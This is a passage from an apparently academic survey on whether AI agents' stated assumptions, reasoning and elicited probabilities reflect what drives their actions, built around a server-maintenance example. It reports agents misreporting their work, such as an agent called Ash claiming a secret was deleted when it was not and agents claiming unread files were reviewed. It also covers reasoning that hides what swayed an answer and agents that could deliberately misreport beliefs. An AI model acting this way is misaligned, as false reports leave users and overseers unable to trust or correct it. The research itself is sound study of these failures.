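The best argument for using the agent's list of assumptions as its model is that the list can affect the agent's choices. When the agent writes an assumption before choosing a command, that assumption is part of its context when it chooses. A person's explanation of a decision, by contrast, may only describe a choice they had already made.

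In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested this in a small simulated file system. The agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. From time to time, a background job locked or unlocked one file and announced which file, but not whether it was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. When Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, acted without written reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file violated a lock. When it reasoned in writing before each command, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%. For Qwen3.5-9B, written reasoning reduced the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

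They then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and gave the agent the reasoning it had written for the other history. Qwen3-8B followed reasoning that treated the file as unlocked even when its history showed the file was locked, moving the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. With the same reasoning, it moved the file in 45 pairs when the file really was unlocked. With the reasoning it had written for the locked history, it never moved the locked file.

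An agent's stated assumptions can serve as its model only while they stay in the context. By default, the software for both models deletes the reasoning from earlier turns and keeps only the visible replies, so an assumption in the agent's private reasoning may be gone by the next command. Notes that are kept can mislead the agent once they are out of date. When a retained note correctly described a file as unlocked and a later event locked it, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 of 75 cases if it did not reason afresh. Without the note, it did so in 10. The list of assumptions therefore has to stay in the context, and the agent has to revise it as the server changes.

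### Model-First Reasoning

Kumar and Rana (2025), in *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, propose a more structured list. They first prompt the language model to list the relevant entities, the state variables (properties that can change), the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and the constraints, without proposing a solution. They then prompt it to write a plan using only that list.

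For the server, the entities might be the database, the log files and the disk. The state variables would include whether the database is running and whether each log is open. *Delete old logs* might have the precondition that no process has the files open, and a constraint might require the database to be running at the end. This looks much like a planning model, but it has no costs, so it can't show that one plan is better than another. Kumar and Rana also let the language model write the list in prose, which a planner couldn't use without translation.

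They compared the method with two common ways of prompting. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons step by step, and in ReAct, it alternates reasoning with actions and their results. The tasks included medication scheduling, route planning and logic puzzles, and the language models included versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

| Method | Constraint violations | Unstated assumptions | Structural clarity |
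|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | Medium | Frequent | Low |
| ReAct | Medium to low | Occasional | Medium |
| Model-First Reasoning | Low | Rare | High |

These results are weak evidence. Kumar and Rana rated selected examples themselves, and they don't report the number of examples or any error rates. They write in the abstract that ablation studies (tests that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters) confirm that the separate modelling step is critical, but they report no such studies in the paper. Their conclusion that the method "drastically reduces constraint violations" is much stronger than a table of ratings like "low" and "medium" can support.

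The idea has some merit even without the experiments, because a reader can more easily see that a plan ignores a precondition when the agent has listed it than when it is buried in loose prose. But the same language model writes both the list and the plan, and only an instruction connects them. A plan that agrees with the list may still rest on a false assumption, and Kumar and Rana acknowledge that errors in the list carry over into the plan.

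### Why the list is incomplete

In *Circumscription*, the computer scientist John McCarthy describes a difficulty with any such list, known as the qualification problem. He considers a program that writes down what it knows as logical sentences and deduces what to do. Crossing a river in a rowing boat requires the oars and rowlocks to be present and unbroken. If someone adds these conditions to the program's rule for using the boat, someone else can always think of another. Listing every condition for success would make the rule almost impossible to apply.

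A classical planner's preconditions list everything the planner requires, because it checks nothing else. They can still omit conditions that the plan needs in order to succeed, since classical planners don't solve the qualification problem. For example, the engineer who writes a planning model for a river crossing may forget that the boat must not leak, and the plan may then fail.

A language-model agent's list contains only the assumptions it happened to write down, so a reader can't tell from the list why something is missing. If the list for the server leaves out backups, the agent may have found a recent backup and thought it too obvious to include, decided that old logs don't need one, or never considered the matter.

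This undermines half of the original method, which both adds statements to the user's model and removes them. Even if the agent has a coherent model and lists only statements that belong to it, the set of stated assumptions $S$ guarantees only that

$$S \subseteq \Gamma(M^R)$$

This is enough for additions. To remove a belief, we need to know that it is absent from the whole of $\Gamma(M^R)$, and its absence from $S$ doesn't establish that. For example, if the user believes that deletion requires a backup, a planner whose model lacks that precondition gives them grounds to drop the belief, but an agent not mentioning it doesn't. A user who dropped the belief for that reason might lose data.

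McCarthy's proposal, circumscription, is a formal way of jumping to the conclusion that the known facts are the only relevant ones. He presents this conclusion as a conjecture that new facts can overturn. A user who treats the agent's list as complete makes the same kind of conjecture, usually without noticing. The user can ask the agent about a missing item, and even ask for the probability that deletion will crash the database, but the answer is an elicited belief that needs its own checks.

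### From stated reasons to actions

An agent might also write one thing and do another. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) studied this with agents playing Texas Hold'em poker, where a program could work out a reasonable move for every hand. Wang separated two possible failures, a decision that does not follow from the agent's reasoning and an action that does not match its decision.

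The agents almost always made the move they had announced. When Wang read the decision from a line that began with an explicit label, the action differed from the decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An earlier program, which searched the agents' prose for phrases such as "should raise", had found mismatches in 26.4% and 22.0% of cases. Those figures were too high because agents often mention several moves before settling on one, and the program often picked the wrong phrase.

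The remaining gap is between the agent's reasoning and its decision. In a further test, the agent had to write out its estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance that would justify paying to stay in the hand, the rule for comparing the two, and its decision. In one hand, Haiku gave the two chances as 0.42 and 0.167. The rule it had just written required a raise whenever the first exceeded the second by more than 0.05, but Haiku only called, saying its hand was of "marginal strength".

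A third of the Haiku errors that Wang could interpret were misapplied rules of this kind. The rest came from poor estimates or close decisions. In 99.5% of the misapplications, Haiku played more cautiously than the rule required. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length, made this mistake much less often.

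The prompt had supplied the rule, so Haiku may have copied it without adopting it. Its play suggests a rule that also requires the hand to look strong. That unlisted condition is the important part for reconciliation, because a user who knew the written rule and both numbers would still have predicted the wrong move. The server agent could likewise write that it stops only services with open log files and then stop another service as a precaution.

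Wang's results support asking agents to label their decisions clearly, since a labelled decision predicts the next action well, but not assuming that the listed reasons are sufficient for the decision. The evidence comes from one game and three models that are no longer among the strongest, and the difference between Haiku and DeepSeek-Reasoner suggests that the size of the gap varies by model.

### False claims about the task and the work

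Some stated assumptions are false even though the agent has seen the correct information. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) studies agents that look at several options, choose one and then describe it incorrectly. An agent might recommend one laptop but credit it with the battery life of another. It might also present the user's requirement as an observed fact, claiming that the chosen jacket is waterproof only because the user asked for a waterproof one. In other cases, the agent contradicts what it saw.

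The researchers tested four open-weight models in four domains, and this failure appeared in all 16 combinations. The share of affected tasks ranged from 0.4% for Gemma-4-31B in retail customer service to 54.1% for Qwen3-32B in telecoms support. The failure also occurred in tasks that agents completed correctly, including 17.1% of Qwen3-32B's successful telecoms tasks. The rates for online shopping, from 26.8% to 46.8%, don't show how common the failure normally is, because the researchers deliberately used a set with more of these failures.

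On a server with two databases, the agent might see that the reporting database has its logs open but write that the main one does. Repeating the user's own beliefs is a worse problem for reconciliation. In the shopping tasks, 63.3% to 96.4% of the faulty claims, depending on the language model, turned a user's requirement into a fact. If the user writes "delete the old logs, nothing uses them any more", the agent may list "no process uses the old logs" without checking. The user then finds that the agent's model agrees with their own, but only because the agent repeated their assumption.

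Agents also make false claims about their own work. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in agents that had email accounts and could run commands. One researcher told an agent called Ash a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After repeated requests, it reset its local email setup, which cut off its own access to the account, and claimed that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

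Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that such failures happen and did not measure how often, but other researchers have since done so. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sets of files to review. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even by a lenient standard that required it to have seen only one distinctive line of each file. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose the gap. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports from real programming sessions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents falsely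 claim success more often on easier tasks, after very little exploration.

When the agent reports finished work, such as "old logs deleted, database restarted", both the user and the agent may plan the next job on the assumption that the report is true. The user can check such a claim against the record of commands and their output, but no similar record shows why the agent chose a command.

### Whether written reasoning produces the answer

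Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as information flowing from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer by a route that bypasses the written reasoning, even if that reasoning is plausible.

Doubts about faithfulness go back at least to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues put hints in prompts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that models often gave the answer the hint suggested without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, cite a 2025 finding that even models trained specifically to reason acknowledged using a hint less than 20% of the time.

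More recent work suggests that faithfulness depends on whether the model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer. Jia and Mu took correct written solutions, changed one step to make it wrong, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model relies on the text, the error should carry through to the answer. For Gemma-2-9B, this happened in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. The kinds of errors introduced differed between subjects, which could have explained the trend, but when Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the error still carried through in 64.5% of cases on difficult arithmetic, about 16 times the rate for school mathematics. On easy problems, the model usually reached the right answer despite the altered step.

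The file-lock task was difficult in this sense because the agent had to combine several announcements to know which files were locked. This may be why its written reasoning had so much influence. Stopping a database before maintenance is easier, and the agent could propose it out of habit, without relying on any reason it writes down. The written reason deserves more trust if the agent had to work out from a long series of outputs which process was using which file. However, Jia and Mu used small models, and they tested whether the text constrains the answer, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. A model can follow its written steps even if it wrote them because of something the text never mentions.

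If the user disputes one of the agent's assumptions, changing that line and keeping the rest of the reasoning may achieve little. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about locks in the agent's finished reasoning, its decision to move the file changed in just one pair of histories. They also gave Qwen3-8B an accurate table of all the locks just before it chose a command. This reduced violations from 49% of attempts to 32%, whereas the model's own reasoning reduced them to 6%. The agent seems to have relied mostly on the conclusions in its reasoning, such as a decision to move a particular file, and much less on the facts beside them. It therefore has to reason again from the corrected fact, and its claim to have accepted the correction doesn't show that it has done so.

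### One sentence about the database

The server agent gave a reason specific to this server: "the database holds the logs open". Without it, the user might have suspected that the agent was following a general rule or a habit. The user can check the reason by listing the open files, and can look through the earlier commands to see whether the agent also listed them or only guessed.

It does not give the user the precondition that explained the plan in the classical version of the example. The sentence describes the current state, and adding it to the user's model changes nothing by itself. In that model, deleting the logs has no preconditions, so deletion alone still works and still costs less than the agent's three actions. The plan becomes optimal only if the user also believes two things that the agent left out:

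- *delete old logs* requires the files to be closed;
- *stop database* closes them.

An experienced administrator may already believe both, in which case the sentence completes the explanation, but the same true sentence explains nothing to someone who believes neither.

The sentence also leaves open why the files have to be closed. The agent may expect the database to crash otherwise. A more ordinary reason on a Linux server is that deleting a file that a program has open removes its name, but the disk space stays occupied until the program closes it. Deleting the logs while the database was running would then be harmless, but it would not free any space.

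The difference matters because many databases can close their current log file and start a new one without stopping. If disk space is the only problem, two actions would fix it without interrupting service: switching to a new log file and deleting the old ones. A user who knows this has a better plan than the agent's, even if they accept everything the agent wrote. From the sentence alone, they can't tell whether the agent had a reason to reject this option or never considered it.

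## Beliefs elicited by questioning and tested against decisions

The user can also question the agent directly. Unlike the agent's own list of assumptions, a question can be about anything, including a step that the plan leaves out. For example, the user might ask how likely deleting the logs is to free the disk space if the database keeps running. If the agent answers 60%, that is an elicited belief, which is an answer or probability that an agent gives when asked about a particular claim.

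A language model will produce a probability for almost any claim, but it is much harder to show that the probability is related to the commands the agent runs.

### Why one answer is not enough

The server agent may say "about 60%" because careful administrators tend to talk that way, while its choice of commands depends on something else. It might also sound sure of its reason for stopping the database because it has already proposed doing so. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gave models a two-stage test in which they could abstain, and found that a model's reported confidence followed its commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

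Repeating a question doesn't necessarily help elicit a model's beliefs. In *From Drift to Coherence*, language models generated a series of answers to the same multiple-choice question, and their predictions drifted over the early answers even though they had learned nothing new about the question.

Researchers often check whether reported probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the claims given a probability of 60% turn out to be true. Reconciliation instead needs the agent to act on the probabilities it reports, even when it is badly wrong about a server. Calibration does not guarantee this, because an agent can report well-calibrated probabilities and ignore them when it acts.

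A better test compares the stated belief with a decision about the same case. This is awkward with people, because stating a belief can change what someone does next. A researcher can instead ask a language model for a probability in one context and a decision in another, so that neither answer can influence the other. Whether the two questions share a context may matter a good deal. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares answers from a single dialogue with answers from separate dialogues, and notes that earlier work had largely ignored the difference.

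### Two conditions on a reported probability

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, worked out what the comparison should show if the reported probability is the belief behind the decision. Suppose a model receives evidence $x$ about a patient. Let $\theta$ be 1 if the patient has a certain disease and 0 if not. Let $p$ be the probability of disease that the model reports in one context, and let $a$ be the action it chooses in the other. The researchers know $\theta$ but don't give it to the model.

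Their first condition is sufficiency. Once the reported probability is known, the action should carry no further information about the outcome:

$$\Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p, a) = \Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p)$$

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of disease for each of 40 patients, and 12 of them have it, so the reports are perfectly calibrated. The model also diagnoses the disease in 20 of the patients. Ten of those 20 have it, compared with two of the other 20. The diagnoses help separate sick patients from healthy ones, which the identical reports can't do, so the model must have used information that its reports left out.

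The second condition is monotonicity, which means that choices should shift consistently as the reported probability rises. With two actions, this just means that a model that reports a higher chance of disease should diagnose the disease at least as often. With more actions, let $q_a(p)$ be the probability of choosing action $a$ after reporting $p$, and let $d_a$ be how much more the agent values that action when the disease is present than when it is absent. Then, for any two reports $p < p'$,

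$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \;\le\; \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a$$

The inequality means that a higher reported risk should move the agent's choices toward the actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. The condition is strict if the average rises every time the choice probabilities change. The test doesn't require knowing the agent's values beforehand, because it searches for any values $d_a$ that satisfy the inequality.

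Both conditions follow from a loose model of rational choice. The agent picks the probabilities $\lambda_a$ of its actions to maximise

$$\sum_a \lambda_a \big[\,p\,u(a,1) + (1-p)\,u(a,0)\,\big] - R(\lambda)$$

Here $u(a,\theta)$ is the value to the agent of taking action $a$ when the outcome is $\theta$. The term $R$ allows for noisy or cautious choices instead of the best action every time. The evidence $x$ affects this expression only through $p$, so given $p$, the action should provide no further information about the outcome.

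The agent's values may depend on the action and the outcome, but not directly on the evidence. Without that restriction, any behaviour would pass the test. For example, if an agent diagnosed everyone over 50, a preference for diagnosing people over 50 could explain its behaviour, even if it had no beliefs about disease.

### Results from four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues used four diagnosis tasks. Two came from real records of heart disease and diabetes. The other two came from probability models that a pediatrician had built for babies and children with fever or persistent crying. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, repeating each case five times. The language models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

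Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of task and model. Recalibrating the reported probabilities didn't fix this. To measure how large the failures were, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the patients' true conditions, first from the reported probability alone and then from both the probability and the decision.

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error after adding the decision | Tasks with strictly monotone choices |
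|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is true on average, but their size varied widely between tasks. On heart disease, adding the decision reduced prediction error by 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22.4% for DeepSeek-R1. On diabetes, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed the formal test even though adding its decisions reduced the error by 0.00%. A failed test is therefore weak evidence of how misleading a reported belief would be in practice.

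Monotonicity held up better. Choices were strictly monotone in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with choices that sometimes didn't move but never moved the wrong way. Llama 4 Scout violated the condition outright on the fever task. No model was strictly monotone on the diabetes task.

### What passing the tests would establish

Yamin and colleagues also prove the converse. If both conditions hold, there is a loosely rational agent that truly holds the reported belief and behaves exactly as the tested model does. The two conditions are therefore all that anyone can test from reports, decisions and outcomes without making assumptions about the agent's values.

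A model that passes the test behaves, on the tested cases, just like an agent that holds the reported belief, but it may not hold that belief. Yamin and colleagues liken passing to a failure to falsify the report, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

An agent whose decisions never vary can also pass. Suppose the server agent stops the database before every maintenance job. Its decisions then carry no information about the outcome and never move in the wrong direction, so it meets the weak form of both conditions whatever probabilities it reports. To find out whether a belief guides the agent, the user needs some cases where it stops the database and some where it doesn't.

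### One number behind sixteen answers

People's stated beliefs also fit their choices imperfectly, yet most of us would say that people have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder therefore used a less strict test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They treated each answer as a noisy measurement of a hidden number and asked whether that number alone could predict everything else the model did with the case.

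The researchers used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Every case had one unknown yes-or-no fact, such as whether the patient had the disease. For each case, they collected 16 outputs: a numerical probability, two multiple-choice ratings of likelihood, and 13 decisions.

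Twelve of the decisions came in sets of three that should have the same answer. For example, one prompt might tell the model to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. A third made missing a sick patient four times as bad as screening a healthy one. An agent that only maximises its expected score should say yes to all three when the probability of disease is 20% or more.

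The hidden number $z$ lies between 0 and 1. For each decision $j$, Smolin and Wilder fitted a curve that gives the chance of a yes:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a_j = 1)}{\Pr(a_j = 0)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The constant $\alpha_j$ shifts the point at which the model starts to answer yes, and $\beta_j$ determines how sharply it switches. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a higher $z$ always makes a yes more likely. The formula therefore assumes the monotonicity that Yamin and colleagues tested for, so it can't fit an erratic model well.

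They fitted the curves on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by how often these put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their outputs. The weakest of the nine models scored much lower, and accuracy broadly rose with general capability. Giving each case a second hidden number made almost no difference.

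For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate for areas and ways of posing the decision that were left out of the fitting. This is useful for predicting how an agent will act on a new kind of job. A precondition inferred from an agent's maintenance plans is more credible if it also predicts what the agent does in a script. The server agent discussed earlier behaved inconsistently between the two.

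Running sixteen prompts per claim would be a lot of work for a user. But for the best models, the single numerical report recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that the other outputs provided together. It recovered considerably less for weak models.

However, an informative report can't always be taken at face value. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often switched from no to yes at different values of $z$ on equivalent problems. These models tended to require a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same risk in another form. The strongest models showed little of this difference. With a weak agent, a user could know that 60% means "more likely than 40%" without knowing what the agent will do at 60%.

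These results suggest another explanation for why sufficiency failed universally. If a report is a noisy measurement of a belief, the decision in a second context is another measurement of the same belief, with different noise. The two together then predict the outcome better than the report alone, even if both come from a single belief. Smolin and Wilder tested sufficiency again with the inferred number in place of the report. For highly capable models, the remaining violations averaged below 5% in relative terms. The inferred number was partly based on the decisions, which probably made this version of the test easier to pass. Wilder is an author of both studies, so they aren't independent confirmations of each other.

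### Asking the instance that did the reasoning

One source of disagreement is the reasoning that modern language models usually write out before they answer, which differs each time. Two contexts that start with the same patient may contain different arguments by the time the model answers, so "noise" is too simple a description of this disagreement.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's reported probabilities depend on the reasoning that precedes them, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each area, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about the unknown fact, without asking it for a number. They then copied each piece five times and asked for a probability in every copy, which gave 750 reports for each model and area. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically explained about half of the variance in the reports for a given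 case.

So if someone opens a fresh conversation, describes the server and asks about the logs, the answer comes from an instance that may have reasoned its way to a different view. A mismatch between that answer and the original agent's plan doesn't show that the original agent acted against its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's other branching result, that evidence from the same instance usually predicts its answers better, suggests copying the context in which the agent worked and asking the copy.

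Copying also lets the user question an agent after it has planned without changing the original context. The question still changes the copy, but the user can run other copies without the question to see what the agent would do. The best time to copy is after the agent has reasoned and before it decides, if its text has such a point. Copies made before the reasoning will each do their own, and a copy made after the agent has announced its plan may defend that plan.

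### Bets, challenges and new evidence

Other studies reach much less favourable conclusions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models to state a probability, and also measured confidence indirectly, by the probability a model assigned to the letter for "true" as its next token and by how often it gave the same answer in 100 attempts.

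In the betting test, the models estimated the probability of future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they saw the market's probability and placed a bet. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it if the market's probability is 45%. No model bet in line with its reported belief more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs more than half the time.

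The models had seen the market's probability only when they bet, but that doesn't seem to explain the mismatch. A model that moved partway from its stated 60% toward the market's 45% would make a smaller bet in the same direction. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin. Their bets were also fairly stable, since the directions they chose under two different scoring rules had a correlation of around 85% to 90%. Something consistent that the elicited probabilities did not capture seems to have guided the bets.

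*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty but kept answering questions when the penalty for a wrong answer was high enough that they should have abstained.

In another test, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. A consistent model should defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 (the reverse) to 1 (perfect consistency), GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of one token, and 0.64 when they measured it by repeated sampling. The model's willingness to change its answers was the same in both calculations, so whether it appeared consistent depended on how the researchers elicited its confidence.

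The third test was about new evidence. A model read part of a patient's record and gave a probability of diabetes, $p_1$. It then read the rest of the record, $E$, and gave a second probability, $p_2$. The researchers also elicited how likely that evidence would be if the patient had diabetes ($D$) and if not ($\neg D$). According to Bayes' theorem, the second probability should have been

$$p_2^* = \frac{P(E \mid D)\,p_1}{P(E \mid D)\,p_1 + P(E \mid \neg D)\,(1-p_1)}$$

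The actual answers were far from this, with an average squared difference of 0.06 for Llama and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other models. Even 0.06 corresponds to a typical gap of about 24 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, despite the additional evidence. Each of these probabilities came from a single token, with no written reasoning.

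Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for language models to take in evidence and measured the information processing gap, which is how far an update departs from Bayes' theorem. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others appeared to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the language models' probabilistic models of the world are wrong. A correct calculation from bad probability estimates can give a worse answer than a rough judgement.

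This complicates reconciliation. If the agent's separate beliefs imply one answer but its overall judgement is another, an explanation built from those beliefs may be clear and coherent but irrelevant to what the agent does.

Incoherence can also appear without new evidence. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the overall probability of a disease, its probability given each possible value of another fact about the patient, and the probability of each value. The overall probability should equal the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each value. The models usually missed it by much more than a statistical baseline did. The models that did best on the decision tests were not consistently the best here, so a model can act on its reports even if those reports are inconsistent with each other.

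Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem, at least among models that had only been pre-trained. But in the strategic games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models that updated in a roughly Bayesian way in early rounds did so less and less as the games went on. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that models overreacted to new data in a biochemical search task. Both problems could affect an agent that has spent hours on a server, because it has a long context and keeps receiving new command output.

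### Why the verdicts differ

Part of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers tested. Smolin and Wilder show detailed results for models up to GPT-5.6 Terra, which is much stronger than any model in the study by Pal and colleagues, and they found that weak models were less coherent. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the older GPT-4o in the test of challenged answers.

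The prompts differed too. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every answer. In some of the tests by Pal and colleagues, the model had to report its belief as a single letter but could reason at length before betting. If reasoning changes what a model concludes, its bets may well not match its reported beliefs. Pal and colleagues think their elicitation methods partly explain the mismatch, and that models may also lack a fixed internal confidence. They argue that researchers should judge elicitation methods by how well they predict actions, as well as by calibration.

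The papers differ most in what counts as a failure. Suppose a model reports a 60% probability for an event but turns down a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Pal and colleagues would call this inconsistent, because the optimal choice is to accept. Yamin and colleagues don't assume that the model's goal is to maximise points. It may give extra weight to losses, and it passes their tests as long as its refusals carry no information about the event beyond the reported probability and become no more common as that probability rises. Smolin and Wilder would fit a high threshold for accepting bets and then try to predict the model's next choice, so the refusal is not a problem if the model refuses predictably. Chen and colleagues study how a probability changes with evidence, so they can learn nothing from a single refusal.

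Smolin and Wilder's standard, predictability, suits reconciliation best because it is closest to what a user needs from an explanation. But explaining a refusal at a probability of 60% also requires the threshold for acting, which reflects how the agent weighs the possible costs. A planning model would record the two separately, the probability in an action's effects and the threshold in its cost. A user who learns only the probability and assumes that the agent weighs costs as they do can still be surprised by its plan.

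### From facts to preconditions

Nearly all these experiments are about one yes-or-no fact that is already settled, such as whether a patient has diabetes, or about an event that the model can't influence. Smolin and Wilder limit their claims to facts of this kind and to single decisions. Reconciliation needs beliefs about what each action in a sequence requires and causes.

A precondition can be turned into two yes-or-no questions about the result of an action. Believing that *delete old logs* requires *database stopped* roughly means believing that deletion will probably work if the database has stopped and probably fail if it hasn't. The two answers have to be compared, because an agent that expects deletion to fail either way doesn't hold this belief.

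None of these studies shows that language models' beliefs about actions are as coherent as their beliefs about patients or werewolves. The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of facts and actions. A planning model with 20 facts and ten actions has 600 possible statements, because each fact could be a precondition of each action, or something the action makes true or false. Yamin and colleagues needed 200 cases to test a single probability. Questioning can't realistically recover an agent's whole model, but it may be able to check the two or three statements an explanation depends on.

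### Questioning the server agent

Suppose the server agent has inspected the server and reasoned about the job, but has not yet proposed its plan. The user saves the context at this point and makes a large number of copies. In each copy, the user asks just one question, and the answers to each question, averaged over 20 copies, are as follows. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Question | Average answer |
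|---|---|
| How likely is it that the database has the old logs open? | 80% |
| If the logs are open, how likely is it that deleting them will free the space? | 10% |
| If the logs are closed, how likely is it that deleting them will free the space? | 95% |
| How likely is it that deleting the logs now, with the database running, will free the space? | 60% |

The first three answers imply that the fourth should be

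$$0.80 \times 0.10 + 0.20 \times 0.95 = 0.27$$

The agent's direct answer, a 40% chance of failure, is therefore far too optimistic given its more specific answers, which imply 73%. A user who had asked only the last question would conclude that the agent thinks deletion will probably work, and would find the decision to stop the database hard to understand.

The agent's choices can show which figure is the better guide. In further copies, the user asks no questions about probability and has the agent choose between stopping the database first, which takes it down for 12 minutes, and deleting the logs while it runs. If the user says a failed deletion would cause $L$ minutes of downtime, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of failure is more than $12/L$.

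| Downtime after a failed deletion | Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above | Best choice if the chance is 40% | Best choice if the chance is 73% | Copies in which the agent stops the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | Delete | Delete | 4 of 20 |
| 24 minutes | 50% | Delete | Stop | 17 of 20 |
| 60 minutes | 20% | Stop | Stop | 20 of 20 |
| 240 minutes | 5% | Stop | Stop | 20 of 20 |

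The agent's choices shift in the right direction as the consequences of failure get worse, and they fit a 73% chance of failure better than a 40% chance, though only the 24-minute row distinguishes the two. That row could also be explained by the agent believing the chance is 40% but being more cautious than the stated consequences justify. To check, the user can make copies that state the chance of failure as 40% and keep the downtime at 24 minutes. If the agent then deletes the logs without stopping the database in 18 of 20 copies, caution is a poor explanation.

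The agent could still be following a rule or habit, so the user also needs to change the facts. In another set of copies, the command output shows that no process has the logs open. The agent's own answers now imply a 5% chance of failure, and with 24 minutes at stake it should delete the files without stopping the database. If it stops the database in one copy out of 20, its choice depends on whether the logs are open. If it stops the database in 19, it probably stops services before maintenance as a general practice, and the precondition about open files doesn't explain its plan, however confidently the agent reports it.

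If the agent passes this test and also gives a 98% chance that stopping the database will close the files, the user has the two beliefs that the agent's one-sentence reason left out, and some evidence that the agent acts on them. But this evidence comes from one server, and a proper test of sufficiency would need many servers on which somebody had tried the deletion. The questions may also have introduced ideas that the planning agent never had, since an agent can answer sensibly about open files without having thought of them when it chose its commands. The copies that only made decisions are better evidence on this point, because nobody had mentioned open files to them.

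The same method can help with the option missing from the agent's plan, which was to switch the database to a new log file and then delete the old ones without downtime. The user adds this as a third choice in some of the copies. If the agent refuses it, the user can ask why and test the answer the same way. Offering an option can make it more attractive, but if the agent takes it in 18 copies out of 20, it probably had no objection and just hadn't considered it. In that case, the original plan wasn't the best one even by the beliefs the agent acts on. A user who learned all those beliefs would still prefer to keep the database running, so the agent should change its plan instead of explaining it.

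## Beliefs read from the agent's internal activations

Questioning an agent may give it new ideas. A researcher can avoid this risk by recording the agent's activations while it plans and examining them later.

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes its input. At each layer, a transformer computes a list of these numbers (a vector) for every token in the context. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the context, so they are specific to one instance of the model. A probe is a small classifier trained to read particular information from these vectors. Anyone can train one on an open-weight model, but companies that run closed models don't normally give users the activations.

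### Training and testing a probe

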